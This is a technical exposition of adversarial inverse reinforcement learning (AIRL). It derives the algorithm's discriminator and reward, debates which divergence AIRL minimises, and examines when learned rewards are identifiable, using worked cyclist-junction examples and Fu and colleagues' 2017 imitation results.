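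A trajectory classifier can also become certain of its answer while the policy is still close to the expert at every step. If the expert's log density exceeds the policy's by an average of only 0.05 per step on the expert's trajectories, the difference adds up to 50 over the episode. Fu and colleagues used 50 demonstrations per task, which gives the classifier only 50 positive examples, and each label applies to a whole episode without indicating which actions distinguished the learner from the expert. They report that such a discriminator "easily overfits and provides poor learning signal for the policy".

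### The single-step discriminator

AIRL applies the same idea to one state-action pair at a time:

$$D_\theta=\frac{\exp f_\theta}{\exp f_\theta+\pi}.$$

Here $f_\theta$ is a trainable network that takes the state and the action as input, and $\pi$ is short for the policy's probability of that action, $\pi(a|s)$. The constant $Z$ has disappeared because $f_\theta$ can absorb it. Each round of training goes as follows:

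1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator by logistic regression to tell the expert's pairs from the learner's. For every pair, including the expert's, this requires the probability that the *learner* would have taken that action.
3. Compute the reward $\log D-\log(1-D)$ for the learner's pairs.
4. Update the policy on this reward. Fu and colleagues used TRPO, but any policy optimisation method will do.

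AIRL uses the same training loop as GAIL, with a different discriminator and reward. Like GAIL, it avoids solving a full planning problem in every round, which was Ho and Ermon's objection to classic IRL. It additionally requires only a policy whose action probabilities take little compute to evaluate.

In their experiments, Fu and colleagues trained the discriminator on samples from the last 20 policies, not only the current one, to reduce forgetting. Luo and colleagues later measured this kind of forgetting in GAIL.

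The reward in step 3 simplifies, because the two denominators cancel:

$$\log D-\log(1-D)=\log\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi}-\log\frac{\pi}{e^{f}+\pi}=f(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s).$$

(In their background section, Fu and colleagues print the policy's reward for GAN-GCL with the opposite sign, which would train the policy to look *unlike* the expert. The algorithm and the appendix have it right.)

The average of $-\log\pi(a|s)$ over the policy's own actions is its entropy in that state. Summed over a trajectory, the policy's objective is therefore

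$$E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \big(f(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\big)\Big]=E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \big(f(s_t,a_t)+H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\Big].$$

This is reinforcement learning with $f$ as the reward and an entropy bonus. In the maximum causal entropy model, the expert maximizes the same objective, apart from discounting, which Fu and colleagues leave out of their derivation. The form of AIRL's discriminator gives the entropy bonus a weight of one, whereas in GAIL the bonus is optional and its weight is adjustable.

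### How closely this follows maximum entropy IRL

Fu and colleagues justify AIRL by arguing that its discriminator follows the same gradient as maximum entropy IRL. For a reward $f_\theta$, the IRL gradient is

$$E_E[\partial_\theta f]-E_{p_\theta}[\partial_\theta f],$$

where $E_E$ averages over the expert's pairs and $E_{p_\theta}$ over the pairs that the optimal policy for $f_\theta$ would visit.

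For the discriminator, the derivative of $\log D$ with respect to $f$ is $1-D$, and that of $\log(1-D)$ is $-D$. Improving the classification therefore means following

$$E_E[(1-D)\,\partial_\theta f]-E_\pi[D\,\partial_\theta f]=E_E[\partial_\theta f]-2E_\mu[D\,\partial_\theta f],$$

where $\mu$ is an equal mixture of the expert's and the learner's pairs. The first terms agree. The second terms agree if weighting the mixture by $2D$ turns it into a sample from the optimal policy for $f_\theta$. Fu and colleagues argue that it does, on the assumption that the learner's policy is already optimal for the current $f_\theta$. AIRL doesn't meet this condition during training, since it makes only one policy update per round.

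Later work found that the assumption isn't sufficient. *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (Arenz and Neumann, 2020) shows that the learner must also match the expert. *f-IRL* (Ni, Sikchi and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same conclusion, that the importance weights are right only at the global optimum.

The cyclist's junction, treated as a complete problem with a single decision, shows the failure. If $f$ is zero for both turns, the optimal policy for $f$ picks each turn with probability 0.5, and we assume the learner follows it. The cyclist turns left with probability 0.73, so the IRL gradient is +0.23 for left and −0.23 for right. The discriminator outputs $1/(1+0.5)=0.67$ for both turns, and its gradient is −0.09 for left and −0.24 for right, so both values of $f$ fall even though the policy was optimal for $f$.

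The mismatch arises because the discriminator uses $\exp f$ as a probability, but here the two values of $\exp f$ add up to 2. If $f$ is $\log 0.5$ for both turns instead, the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere and its gradient is +0.12 and −0.12, which is half the size of the IRL gradient and in the same direction. The same holds in any environment when $f=\log\pi$. But $f$ moves away from $\log\pi$ as soon as the discriminator trains, and equals it again only when the learner has matched the expert. The link to maximum entropy IRL therefore helps identify the points where AIRL can converge, but provides little evidence about whether it will reach them.

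### What the network contains at the end of training

At the ideal end of training, the learner matches the expert and $D$ is ½ for every pair they visit, just as in GAIL. In GAIL this empties the discriminator. In AIRL, $D=½$ means that $\exp f(s,a)=\pi(a|s)$, and the learner's policy is now the expert's. Hence

$$f^*(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a|s),$$

which is the expert's advantage $A(s,a)$ if the expert behaves as the maximum causal entropy model assumes.

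The junction shows the contrast with GAIL. Assume again that the learner reaches it as often as the cyclist does. The table gives the logit and $f$ of the best discriminator for three learners:

| Learner's probability of turning left | Logit, left | Logit, right | $f$, left | $f$, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.38 | −0.62 | −0.31 | −1.31 |
| 0.90 | −0.21 | 0.99 | −0.31 | −1.31 |
| 0.73 (same as the cyclist) | 0 | 0 | −0.31 | −1.31 |

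The logit changes with the learner and is zero when the learner copies the expert perfectly. Adding $\log\pi(a|s)$ to the logit gives the same $f$ for every learner, and its values are the cyclist's advantages from the background section.

The result is this clean only because the learner reaches the junction as often as the cyclist. In general, as Arenz and Neumann point out, the best discriminator has

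$$f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a|s)+\log\frac{\rho_E(s)}{\rho_\pi(s)},$$

where $\rho(s)$ is the frequency with which a policy visits the state. If the learner reaches the junction half as often as the cyclist, both values of $f$ go up by $\log 2$, or 0.69. The trajectory discriminator of Finn and colleagues has no such term, because it divides out the density of the entire trajectory. AIRL divides out only the action probabilities, so until the state frequencies match, $f$ still depends partly on the current learner.

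After convergence, $f$ can train a new policy in the same environment, at least in theory. Suppose a new learner maximises $\log\pi_E$ with an entropy bonus of weight one. In each state its expected reward is

$$\sum_a\pi(a|s)\big(\log\pi_E(a|s)-\log\pi(a|s)\big)=-D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_E(\cdot|s)\big).$$

This is never positive, and it is zero only if the learner acts as the expert does, so the learner does best by copying the expert everywhere. With a bonus weight of 0.1, however, the best policy at an isolated junction would turn left almost every time, because the weaker bonus makes the gap between the two actions count ten times as much. Fu and colleagues report an entropy weight of 0.1 for three of their four imitation tasks but don't explain how it combines with the bonus already in the reward.

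State-action AIRL thus recovers exactly the information in the expert's policy. Its $f^*$ is the trivial estimator from the background section, and a GAIL user could get the same reward by taking the logarithm of the trained policy's action probabilities.

Fu and colleagues found AIRL and GAIL about equally good at imitation, which is unsurprising because both methods use a classifier to fit one number to each state-action pair, update the policy once per round, and stop changing when the learner matches the expert. Separating what the expert wants from how the environment works is the difficult part of learning a useful reward, and AIRL's network does not have to do this. Fu and colleagues call this version efficient for imitation but "less desirable for the purpose of reward learning", and describe the advantage function as a heavily entangled reward.

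### Which divergence AIRL minimises

GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the learner's occupancy measure and the expert's. Published accounts disagree on whether AIRL minimises the forward KL divergence ($D_{KL}(\rho_E\,\|\,\rho_\pi)$ or its counterpart for trajectories) or the reverse KL divergence ($D_{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E)$).

The choice of divergence matters only when the learner cannot match the expert exactly, because otherwise every divergence has the same minimum. Suppose a bollard stands in the middle of a cycle path, and the expert cyclist passes it on the left half the time and on the right half the time. The learner's steering follows a single bell curve. Forward KL heavily penalises the learner for giving low probability to anything the cyclist does, so the learner spreads its steering over both sides and is most likely to ride into the bollard. Reverse KL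 penalises the learner for doing what the cyclist never does, so it settles on one side. Arenz and Neumann note that researchers often prefer reverse KL for this reason.

Fu and colleagues' argument implies that AIRL minimises forward KL over trajectories, since maximum entropy IRL maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, concluded instead that AIRL minimises reverse KL between occupancy measures. They substituted the optimal discriminator, $\rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$, into AIRL's reward, which gives $\log\rho_E-\log\rho_\pi$. The average of this reward over the learner's own state-action pairs is the negative of the reverse KL divergence.

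Ni and colleagues deny that AIRL minimises reverse KL. They observe that Ghasemipour and colleagues reason about an ordinary discriminator, whereas AIRL's has a special form. (Ghasemipour and colleagues also used an ordinary network as the discriminator in their experiments, with no $f$ and no $\log\pi$.) Ni and colleagues argue that if AIRL's discriminator were optimal, $f$ would depend on the current policy and could not be a fixed reward function. They instead classify AIRL as an approximate method for forward KL over trajectories.

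One can test both positions by setting AIRL's logit equal to that of the best discriminator:

$$f(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s)=\log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

This holds whenever $f$ can be any function of state and action and the discriminator is fully trained. The left side is the reward AIRL gives to the policy, and the right side is the reward in the argument of Ghasemipour and colleagues, so the discriminator's special form doesn't change the policy's reward. Ni and colleagues are right that $f$ depends on the current policy before convergence, as the state frequencies in the previous section showed. But the policy's reward is $f-\log\pi$, and the equality holds whether or not $f$ alone is a fixed reward. Their objection is a reason not to read $f$ as the expert's reward during training, but it doesn't refute the claim about reverse KL.

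Ghasemipour and colleagues leave a gap of their own, because the ratio on the right belongs to the policy that produced the discriminator's training data. As soon as the policy changes, the ratio is out of date. Write $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy before the update and $\pi$ for the policy after it, and scale the occupancy measures to sum to one. With $f$ fixed, AIRL's policy objective is then

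$$E_{\rho_\pi}[f-\log\pi]=-D_{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E)+D_{KL}\big(\rho_\pi(s)\,\|\,\rho_{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s)\big).$$

The first term is the one Ghasemipour and colleagues want. The last term rewards the policy for going where its predecessor did not, but it is negligible for small updates, so the policy still moves towards lower reverse KL.

Arenz and Neumann go further, presenting AIRL as a "non-adversarial" method and stating that, with an optimal discriminator, *any* policy that improves on this objective also lowers the reverse KL divergence, however large the step. This appears too strong. Suppose a ride begins at a fork, and each road then runs for 20 steps with no further choices. The cyclist takes each road half the time, while the learner takes the river road on 90% of its rides and the hill road on 10%. A fully trained $f$ is $\log(0.5/0.9)=-0.59$ per step on the river road and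 $\log(0.5/0.1)=1.61$ per step on the hill road. Over 20 steps these total −12 and +32, so the best policy for this $f$ takes the hill road almost every time. This policy greatly improves the objective, but it raises the reverse KL divergence from 0.37 to 0.69.

The error seems to be in a penalty for changing the policy. Arenz and Neumann derive the penalty as a sum over a whole trajectory but then write it as an average per step, which makes it too small by a factor of $1-\gamma$. Their guarantee holds with the full penalty, which AIRL's objective doesn't contain. In practice, TRPO keeps the policy updates small, which AIRL needs as much as GAIL does.

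The two KL labels also describe different parts of the algorithm. Finn and colleagues explain that their trajectory version fits the reward by maximum likelihood, which is forward KL, and then moves the policy toward the distribution implied by that reward under reverse KL. AIRL, which works with single steps, keeps the reverse KL objective for the policy, but its reward update matches maximum likelihood only at convergence.

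The reverse KL result is not specific to AIRL, because it follows from using the logit as the reward, whatever the form of the discriminator. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) associate reverse KL with AIRL but use the logit as the reward for GAIL too. By the same calculation, their GAIL also moves towards lower reverse KL, though it still differs from AIRL in the form of its discriminator.

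Implementations satisfy the identity only approximately. Ghasemipour and colleagues assume that every episode has the same length or the same chance of ending at each step, and neither holds when episodes end because a walking robot falls over. Fu and colleagues trained the discriminator on samples from the last 20 policies, so it compared the expert with a mixture of recent policies rather than with the current policy alone. The network may also be too limited to represent the ratio. In their continuous-control experiments, Fu and colleagues split $f$ into a linear function for the reward and a neural network for a shaping term. The log-probability of a Gaussian policy is quadratic in the action, which a linear function of the action cannot reproduce.

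The identity fails most plainly when $f$ depends on the state alone. Left and right then have the same $f$ at the junction, but their $\log\pi_E$ differs by 1, so training cannot produce the right ratio. State-only AIRL therefore relies on its shaping term, which depends on the next state, to supply this difference.

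## When the learned reward is the expert's reward

State-action AIRL ends with $f=\log\pi_E$, the true reward shaped with the expert's value function. This reward can fail when the dynamics change, because it still rewards an action for the state it used to lead to. Fu and colleagues addressed this by giving the network the state the agent actually reached and splitting its output into a reward and a shaping term.

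### Splitting the network in two

The discriminator keeps its form, but $f$ now takes a whole transition as input, from state $s$ by action $a$ to state $s'$:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

Both $g$ and $h$ are trainable functions, and the action affects $f$ only through the state it leads to. The rest of the training loop stays the same. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward $r$ depends only on the state, then $\log\pi_E=r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$, where $V$ is the expert's soft value function. Setting $g=r$ and $h=V$ therefore gives exactly the ideal $f$, so training should lead $g$ to the reward and $h$ to the value function. After training, one keeps $g$ and discards $h$.

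The restriction on $g$ matters more than the extra term. If $g$ may depend on the action, $f$ can equal $\log\pi_E$ with any $h$ at all, because $g$ makes up the difference. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove the general version. For a given policy and any function $v$ of the state, there is exactly one reward that makes the policy optimal (with an entropy bonus of weight 1) and has $v$ as its value function:

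$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma E[v(s')|s,a].$$

The ten leftover numbers of the cyclist's reward are therefore the values of her ten junctions. State-action AIRL without a shaping term learns the reward with $v=0$, under which all states have the same value. Restricting $g$ to the state rules out every $v$ for which the right-hand side still depends on the action. If the only $v$ left is the true value function, up to a constant, then $g$ is the expert's reward.

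### A junction with its exits swapped

Suppose an agent in state $S$ can go left to $G$, where it collects a reward of 1, or right to $B$, where it collects nothing. The episode then ends, and $\gamma=1$. The values are $V(G)=1$, $V(B)=0$ and $V(S)=\log(e+1)=1.313$. The expert goes left with probability $e/(e+1)=0.731$. A fully trained $f$ is $1-1.313=-0.313$ for left and $0-1.313=-1.313$ for right.

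In the split form, $g(S)$ and $h(S)$ are the same for both actions, so the difference of 1 must come from $h(G)-h(B)$. The agent has no choice in $G$ or $B$, so $f$ is $\log 1=0$ in both. Therefore $g(G)-g(B)$ is also 1, which is the correct value.

After the exits are swapped, left leads to $B$ and right leads to $G$. The table gives the probability of reaching $G$ for a copy of the expert's policy and for two new policies trained with an entropy bonus of weight 1.

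| Policy | Original exits | Swapped exits |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the expert's policy | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Trained on $f(s,a)$ | 73.1% | 26.9% |
| Trained on $g(s)$ | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The state-action reward is still higher for turning left, so it is no better than the copied policy. After the swap, the expert would reach $G$ 73.1% of the time, and only the policy trained on $g$ matches this.

The full split form $g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$ would also have passed this test if computed from the state the agent actually reaches, because it adds only ordinary shaping to $g$.

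### What the two theorems guarantee

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward disentangled, with respect to the true reward and a set of dynamics, if the two rewards have the same optimal policy under every dynamics in the set. Their Theorem 5.1 assumes that the true reward $r(s)$ depends only on the state and that the dynamics satisfy a "decomposability condition". If IRL then finds a state-only reward $r'(s)$ with the same optimal policy as $r$ under those dynamics, $r'$ is disentangled with respect to *all* dynamics. Conversely, Theorem 5.2 shows that a reward that is disentangled with respect to all dynamics must depend only on the state.

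The proof of Theorem 5.1 starts from the fact that two rewards with the same soft-optimal policy have Q-functions that differ by some function $\Phi$ of the state. Putting this into the soft equations gives

$$r'(s)-r(s)=\gamma E[\Phi(s')|s,a]-\Phi(s)\quad\text{for every action } a.$$

The left side does not depend on the action, so the expected $\Phi$ of the next state must be the same for every action. With deterministic dynamics, all states reachable from $s$ in one step must therefore have the same $\Phi$.

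The decomposability condition extends this equality to the whole environment. Two states are "1-step linked" if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Links also chain, so if $s_1$ is linked to $s_2$ and $s_2$ to $s_3$, then $s_1$ is linked to $s_3$. The condition requires every state to be linked to every other. $\Phi$ is then constant, so $r'$ differs from $r$ only by a constant, which does not change any policy.

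A town with a perfect grid of streets fails the condition. If we colour its junctions like a chessboard, each move takes the cyclist to a junction of the other colour. No junction leads to both colours, so black and white junctions never become linked. We can then add 1 to the reward of every white junction and subtract $\gamma$ from that of every black one. The cyclist always reaches a white junction right after a black one, so the two changes cancel after discounting and her behaviour stays the same. In another town where she could also wait at a junction, the altered reward would encourage her to wait at white ones. Cao and colleagues show that whenever the condition fails, there is a group of states that one can enter only from a second group, and the second group leads only to the first.

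The junction with two exits fails the condition too, since nothing leads back to $S$. AIRL can raise $g(S)$ by any amount if it raises $h(S)$ by the same amount. This did no harm after the swap because every episode still passed through $S$ exactly once, but it could matter in an environment where the agent can stay in $S$.

Theorem 5.2 is too broad as Fu and colleagues state it. They allow $r'$ to depend on the next state, but the shaped reward $r(s)+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ depends on the next state and still has the same optimal policy as $r$ under all dynamics. The theorem does hold for rewards on states and actions, because the condition covers all dynamics, including those in which the action has no influence on the next state. Under those dynamics, if the true reward depends only on the state, the expert chooses actions uniformly at random, and a learned reward $r'(s,a)$ leads to the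 same behaviour only if it doesn't depend on the action.

It is unclear how many practical environments satisfy decomposability. Fu and colleagues say that all the environments in their experiments do. They also say that adding an option to stay put in every state ensures it, as long as every state can eventually be reached from every other. Gleave and Toyer call decomposability a strong requirement and could not determine whether standard MuJoCo tasks or Atari games meet it.

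### Random transitions

Fu and colleagues prove only for deterministic dynamics that AIRL itself recovers $g=r$ and $h=V$, up to constants. Theorem 5.1 omits this restriction and is false without it. The error in its proof is the claim that all successors of a state must have the same $\Phi$. With random transitions, only the *expected* values of $\Phi$ have to agree.

Consider three states with the same two actions in each. Action $a$ always leads to state 2, while action $b$ leads to state 1 or state 3 with probability ½ each. Every state can lead to all three, so the decomposability condition holds. Let $\Phi(s)$ be the state's number. The expected value of $\Phi$ at the next state is 2 under both actions, so adding $2\gamma-\Phi(s)$ to the reward doesn't affect the policy, even though this term varies with the state.

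For example, suppose the expert's reward is 1 in state 3 and 0 elsewhere. Up to a constant, the change turns this into a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere. With $\gamma=0.9$, an expert with either reward chooses $b$ 61% of the time. The expert can reach states 1 and 3 only with equal probability, so we can't tell from its choices which one it prefers. If $a$ instead leads to state 1 and $b$ to state 3, the expert chooses $b$ 71% of the time, but a policy trained on the altered reward chooses it only 29% of the time.

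Suppose some state-only reward explains the expert. Cao and colleagues show that this reward is unique up to a constant exactly when every non-constant function of the state has, in at least one state, an expected next value that depends on the action. They show that this condition is equivalent to decomposability when the dynamics are deterministic. The two are also equivalent under random dynamics if each state has at least as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states. The three-state example does not meet this requirement, because it has three possible next states but only two actions. Cao and colleagues criticise Fu and colleagues for not stating precisely what role the actions play in decomposability. With only one action, every state may be linked to every other, but watching the expert reveals nothing about the reward.

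AIRL also has its own difficulty with random transitions. At the training optimum, $f$ has to equal $\log\pi_E(a|s)$ for every transition, but the split form varies with the next state even when the action is the same. In the three-state example, the only exact fit is $h(1)=h(3)=h(2)+½$, which makes $g$ equal to ½, 0 and ½ in states 1, 2 and 3, up to a constant. AIRL would thus divide the reward evenly between states 1 and 3, and a policy trained on this $g$ would not favor either action in the new environment.

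Adding a third action $c$ that always leads to state 1 satisfies the condition of Cao and colleagues, so the true reward becomes the only state-only reward that explains the expert's behavior. AIRL still cannot recover it exactly, because $f$ has the same value whether $b$ or $c$ leads to state 1, although the expert chooses $b$ 44% of the time and $c$ 28%. The discriminator therefore cannot output ½ on every transition, even when the policy copies the expert perfectly. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that in random environments $f$ is only a "single-sample estimate" of the advantage. An exact fit would need the *average* of $h$ over possible next states, which requires an estimate of the dynamics.

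The error may be small in practice. Fu and colleagues also tested AIRL on environments with 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn transition matrices. They report that a state-only $g$ recovered the true reward up to a constant, whereas a state-action reward became a shaped advantage. Four actions in 16 states give 48 equations for the 15 differences in $\Phi$ between states, so a state-only reward should be identifiable in almost any such environment.

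### If the expert cares about the action

If $G$ and $B$ at the two-exit junction are equally good but turning right reduces the expert's reward by 1, the expert again goes left with probability 0.731. The recordings look the same as before, so state-only AIRL again learns $g(G)-g(B)=1$. After $G$ and $B$ are swapped, this expert still goes left 73.1% of the time, as do a copy of its policy and a policy trained on $f(s,a)$. The policy trained on $g$ now goes right 73.1% of the time, because $g$ gives $G$ a higher reward than $B$.

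In the first version of the example, $g$ therefore succeeded because an assumption about the expert was correct. The recordings contain no evidence for that assumption, and state-only AIRL imitates both experts perfectly at the original junction.

In larger environments the recordings can sometimes refute it. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward can explain a policy if and only if a single function $v$ satisfies

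$$\log\pi(a|s)-\log\pi(a_0|s)=\gamma\big(E[v(s')|s,a]-E[v(s')|s,a_0]\big)$$

for all states and actions, where $a_0$ is any fixed reference action. There are usually more equations than states, so a policy that responds to the cost of actions will often violate some of them. State-only AIRL then has no exact solution. As a fallback, Cao and colleagues suggest choosing the $v$ that fits best in the least-squares sense, which makes the resulting reward depend on the action as little as possible.

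Economists have an older way to recover rewards that depend on the action. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, traces it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and calls it the anchor-action assumption: in every state, one already knows the reward for one particular action $a_0$. In a model of shoppers, this might be the reward for buying nothing, which one sets to zero. For this action, the advantage formula becomes

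$$V(s)=r(s,a_0)-\log\pi(a_0|s)+\gamma E[V(s')|s,a_0].$$

The only unknown is $V$, and the solution is unique when $\gamma < 1$. The formula of Cao and colleagues then gives the reward of every other action. The method requires the dynamics, and an error in the anchor's assumed reward affects the rewards computed for all other actions. State-only AIRL instead assumes that all actions in a state have the same reward, which need not be known.

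### A rank condition that proves too little

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend AIRL against its critics and propose to replace decomposability with a condition from linear algebra. They write $b(s)$ for the difference $r'(s)-r(s)$ between the learned and the true reward and start from the equation in the proof of Theorem 5.1. Then they average it over the expert's actions. With $P$ for the matrix of transition probabilities between states under the expert's policy, the result is

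$$(\gamma P-I)\,\Phi=b.$$

They claim that the reward is correct up to a constant if $\gamma P-I$ has rank $|S|-1$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1, where $|S|$ is the number of states. They argue that $(\gamma P-I)\Phi=0$ then has only constant solutions, so $\Phi$ and $b$ are both constant.

But the right-hand side of the equation is $b$, which is unknown. Replacing it with zero assumes that the learned reward already equals the true one. The rank is also wrong for any discount factor below 1. The eigenvalues of $\gamma P$ are then at most $\gamma$ in absolute value, so $\gamma P-I$ has full rank, and exactly one $\Phi$ solves the equation for every $b$. The averaged equation therefore rules out no error in the reward. Theorem 5.1 depends on the requirement that $\Phi$ have the same expected next value under each action, and averaging over the actions removes this requirement.

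The three-state example satisfies the rank condition even though its reward is not identifiable. All rows of $P$ are the same, about (0.31, 0.39, 0.31), so $P-I$ has rank 2, which is $|S|-1$.

The condition isn't necessary either. Zhang and colleagues describe an environment in which states 1 and 3 lead only to themselves and state 2 leads to each of the three states with probability ⅓. It is decomposable, but $P-I$ has rank 1, so they conclude that AIRL cannot find the reward. However, if the expert in state 2 picks at random among three actions, each leading with certainty to a different one of the three states, then the dynamics are deterministic and the reward is identifiable up to a constant, by the result of Cao and colleagues.

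In a follow-up, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the rank condition necessary and sufficient and argue that it nearly always holds in large environments. They draw each row of $P$ at random, with all probability vectors equally likely. With high probability, one singular value of $P-I$ is then zero and the others are close to 1. They conclude that failures of transfer come from the variance of the reinforcement learning algorithm and not from AIRL itself. But since the rank condition doesn't guarantee that the reward is identifiable, showing that it holds doesn't clear AIRL. Such matrices also let the agent jump from any state to any other, whereas in a maze it can only reach neighbouring positions. (The follow-up includes an extension for partly known environments, such as those with known obstacles.)

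The follow-up is also inconsistent about the expert. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou first define an expert who maximises reward plus entropy, then use one who always takes the best action. For the second kind of expert, two rewards lead to the same policy whenever they make the same action best in each state. Their Q-functions can therefore differ by more than a function of the state, but the proof starts by assuming that they don't.

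### Whether SAC entangles the reward

Zhang and colleagues also claim that AIRL cannot learn a disentangled reward if it uses soft actor-critic (SAC) to train the policy. They derive

$$r'(s)=r(s)+\gamma E[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s)+\gamma\alpha E[\log\pi(a'|s')],$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight of SAC's entropy bonus and $a'$ is the next action. The last term depends on the policy, which depends on the original dynamics. They argue that proximal policy optimisation (PPO) avoids this term because it maximises plain return.

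The term appears because Zhang and colleagues assume that the expert maximises only return, while the learner also maximises entropy. If both have the same entropy bonus, as AIRL's own theory assumes, the term appears on both sides of the derivation and cancels, leaving the formula behind Theorem 5.1. Zhang and colleagues say that Fu and colleagues based that theorem on the ordinary Bellman equation, but its proof uses the soft Bellman equation.

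Their assumptions are also hard to satisfy together. An expert who maximises plain return normally takes one best action in each state with probability 1, so the logarithm is zero and the extra term vanishes. But the theorem requires SAC's soft-optimal policy to equal the expert's, which is impossible here because SAC's policy gives every action some probability.

Switching to PPO does not remove the entropy bonus, because AIRL's reward for the policy is $f-\log\pi$, which includes a bonus of weight 1 with any algorithm. SAC adds a second bonus, which raises the total weight to $1+\alpha$. The extra weight could well distort the learned reward, but so could an added entropy bonus in PPO or TRPO, and Fu and colleagues used one on most of their tasks. Zhang and colleagues found in experiments that rewards learned with PPO transferred better than those learned with SAC. This result may be correct,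 but their theorem does not explain it.

### Watching experts in several environments

One recording of the expert after the swap would have shown what it is rewarded for at the junction. If it now goes right 73.1% of the time, the reward is for reaching $G$, and if it still goes left, the reward penalizes turning right. More generally, each environment narrows the reward down to a family with one free function $v$, and the true reward must belong to every family. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to identify a reward up to a constant, even if it depends on the action, provided that the experts share the same reward and the environments differ enough in their dynamics or discount factors.

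Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a computable test for whether two environments are enough to identify the reward up to a constant. For each action $a$, let $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ be the transition probability matrices in the two environments, with discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$. The test uses a matrix with one row of blocks per action, in which $I-\gamma_1T^1_a$ sits next to $I-\gamma_2T^2_a$. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank $2|S|-1$. Unlike the condition of Zhang and colleagues, this test keeps the actions separate.

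The two experts can even act in the same environment if one is more patient than the other (has a higher discount factor). Rolland and colleagues show that the reward can then be identified under exactly the condition Cao and colleagues gave for identifying a state-only reward from a single expert. A second, more patient expert thus removes the need to assume that the reward ignores actions, but does not help in the three-state example, where no action separates state 1 from state 3.

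A deadline can play a similar role. On the last step before it, the expert's choices depend only on the immediate reward and the final reward, while earlier choices also depend on rewards from later steps. Cao and colleagues prove that a single environment can be enough if the final reward is known and the reward function stays the same over time. With deterministic dynamics, for example, this holds if the horizon is long enough and the expert can stay in its starting state and reach every other state from there. But the method requires observing how the expert's policy changes as the deadline approaches, and standard AIRL learns a policy that doesn't depend on time.

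Rolland and colleagues prove that, however many experts one watches, the reward is never fully identifiable when the state includes a variable the expert cannot affect, such as the weather on the cyclist's ride. Adding a bonus for sunny days to her reward would not change how she rides in any town. This error is harmless as long as the weather stays beyond her control. Rolland and colleagues therefore also study a weaker goal, and give conditions under which a reward that explains two experts' behavior trains an optimal policy in a third environment, even if it isn't the true reward.

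Assuming an entropy bonus also fixes the scale of the reward, because scaling the reward up makes the expert's choices less random. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study experts who maximise return without an entropy bonus. Multiplying these experts' reward by a positive number doesn't change their behaviour in any environment, so even an unlimited choice of environments reveals the reward only up to scale and an added constant.

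Passing a rank test does not mean that the reward is easy to estimate. The rank of a matrix can change with a tiny error in the transition probabilities, and Rolland and colleagues give a separate condition for estimated ones. Cao and colleagues point out that the answer is stable only if the second-smallest singular value of the equations is not too small compared with the largest. (The smallest is always zero, because of the free constant.)

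*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example of what can go wrong. An agent moves between two states and earns a reward of 1 for each step in the second. In one environment, its two actions have the same effect. In another, their effects differ only in the first state, by a small probability $\beta$. This pair of environments passes the test of Rolland and colleagues for any $\beta$ above zero. But when $\beta$ is small, the experts' choices barely depend on the reward, so a badly wrong reward explains both experts almost as well as the true one. In a third environment, where the agent can decide whether to stay in the rewarding state, a policy trained on the wrong reward loses about 4.81 in value, nearly the reward for five steps in that state.

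## Imitation scores in the environment of the demonstrations

A policy can imitate the expert perfectly in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations, even if the learned reward is badly wrong. Comparisons of how well AIRL and GAIL imitate in that environment are therefore little evidence about the learned rewards, but they do help test the claim that learning a reward doesn't make imitation worse.

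### The 2017 comparison

Fu and colleagues gave AIRL, GAIL and GAN-GCL (the method that classifies whole trajectories) 50 demonstrations on each of four tasks. The demonstrations came from an expert trained with TRPO on the true reward. All three methods also used TRPO, with 10,000 steps of experience per policy update, or 2,000 on Pendulum. Fu and colleagues chose the settings by grid search and averaged the returns over five runs. The table gives these averages, with normalised scores in brackets.

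| Policy | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −179.6 (1) | 1537.9 (1) | 141.1 (1) | 1811.2 (1) | 1 |
| GAIL | −226.0 (0.90) | 1358.7 (0.89) | 140.2 (0.99) | 1642.8 (0.94) | 0.93 |
| State-action AIRL | −204.7 (0.95) | 1238.6 (0.82) | 139.1 (0.99) | 1839.8 (1.01) | 0.94 |
| State-only AIRL | −221.5 (0.91) | 1089.3 (0.73) | 136.4 (0.97) | 891.9 (0.67) | 0.82 |
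| GAN-GCL | −261.5 (0.83) | 460.6 (0.35) | −10.6 (0.01) | −670.7 (0.11) | 0.32 |
| Random | −654.5 (0) | −108.1 (0) | −11.5 (0) | −988.4 (0) | 0 |

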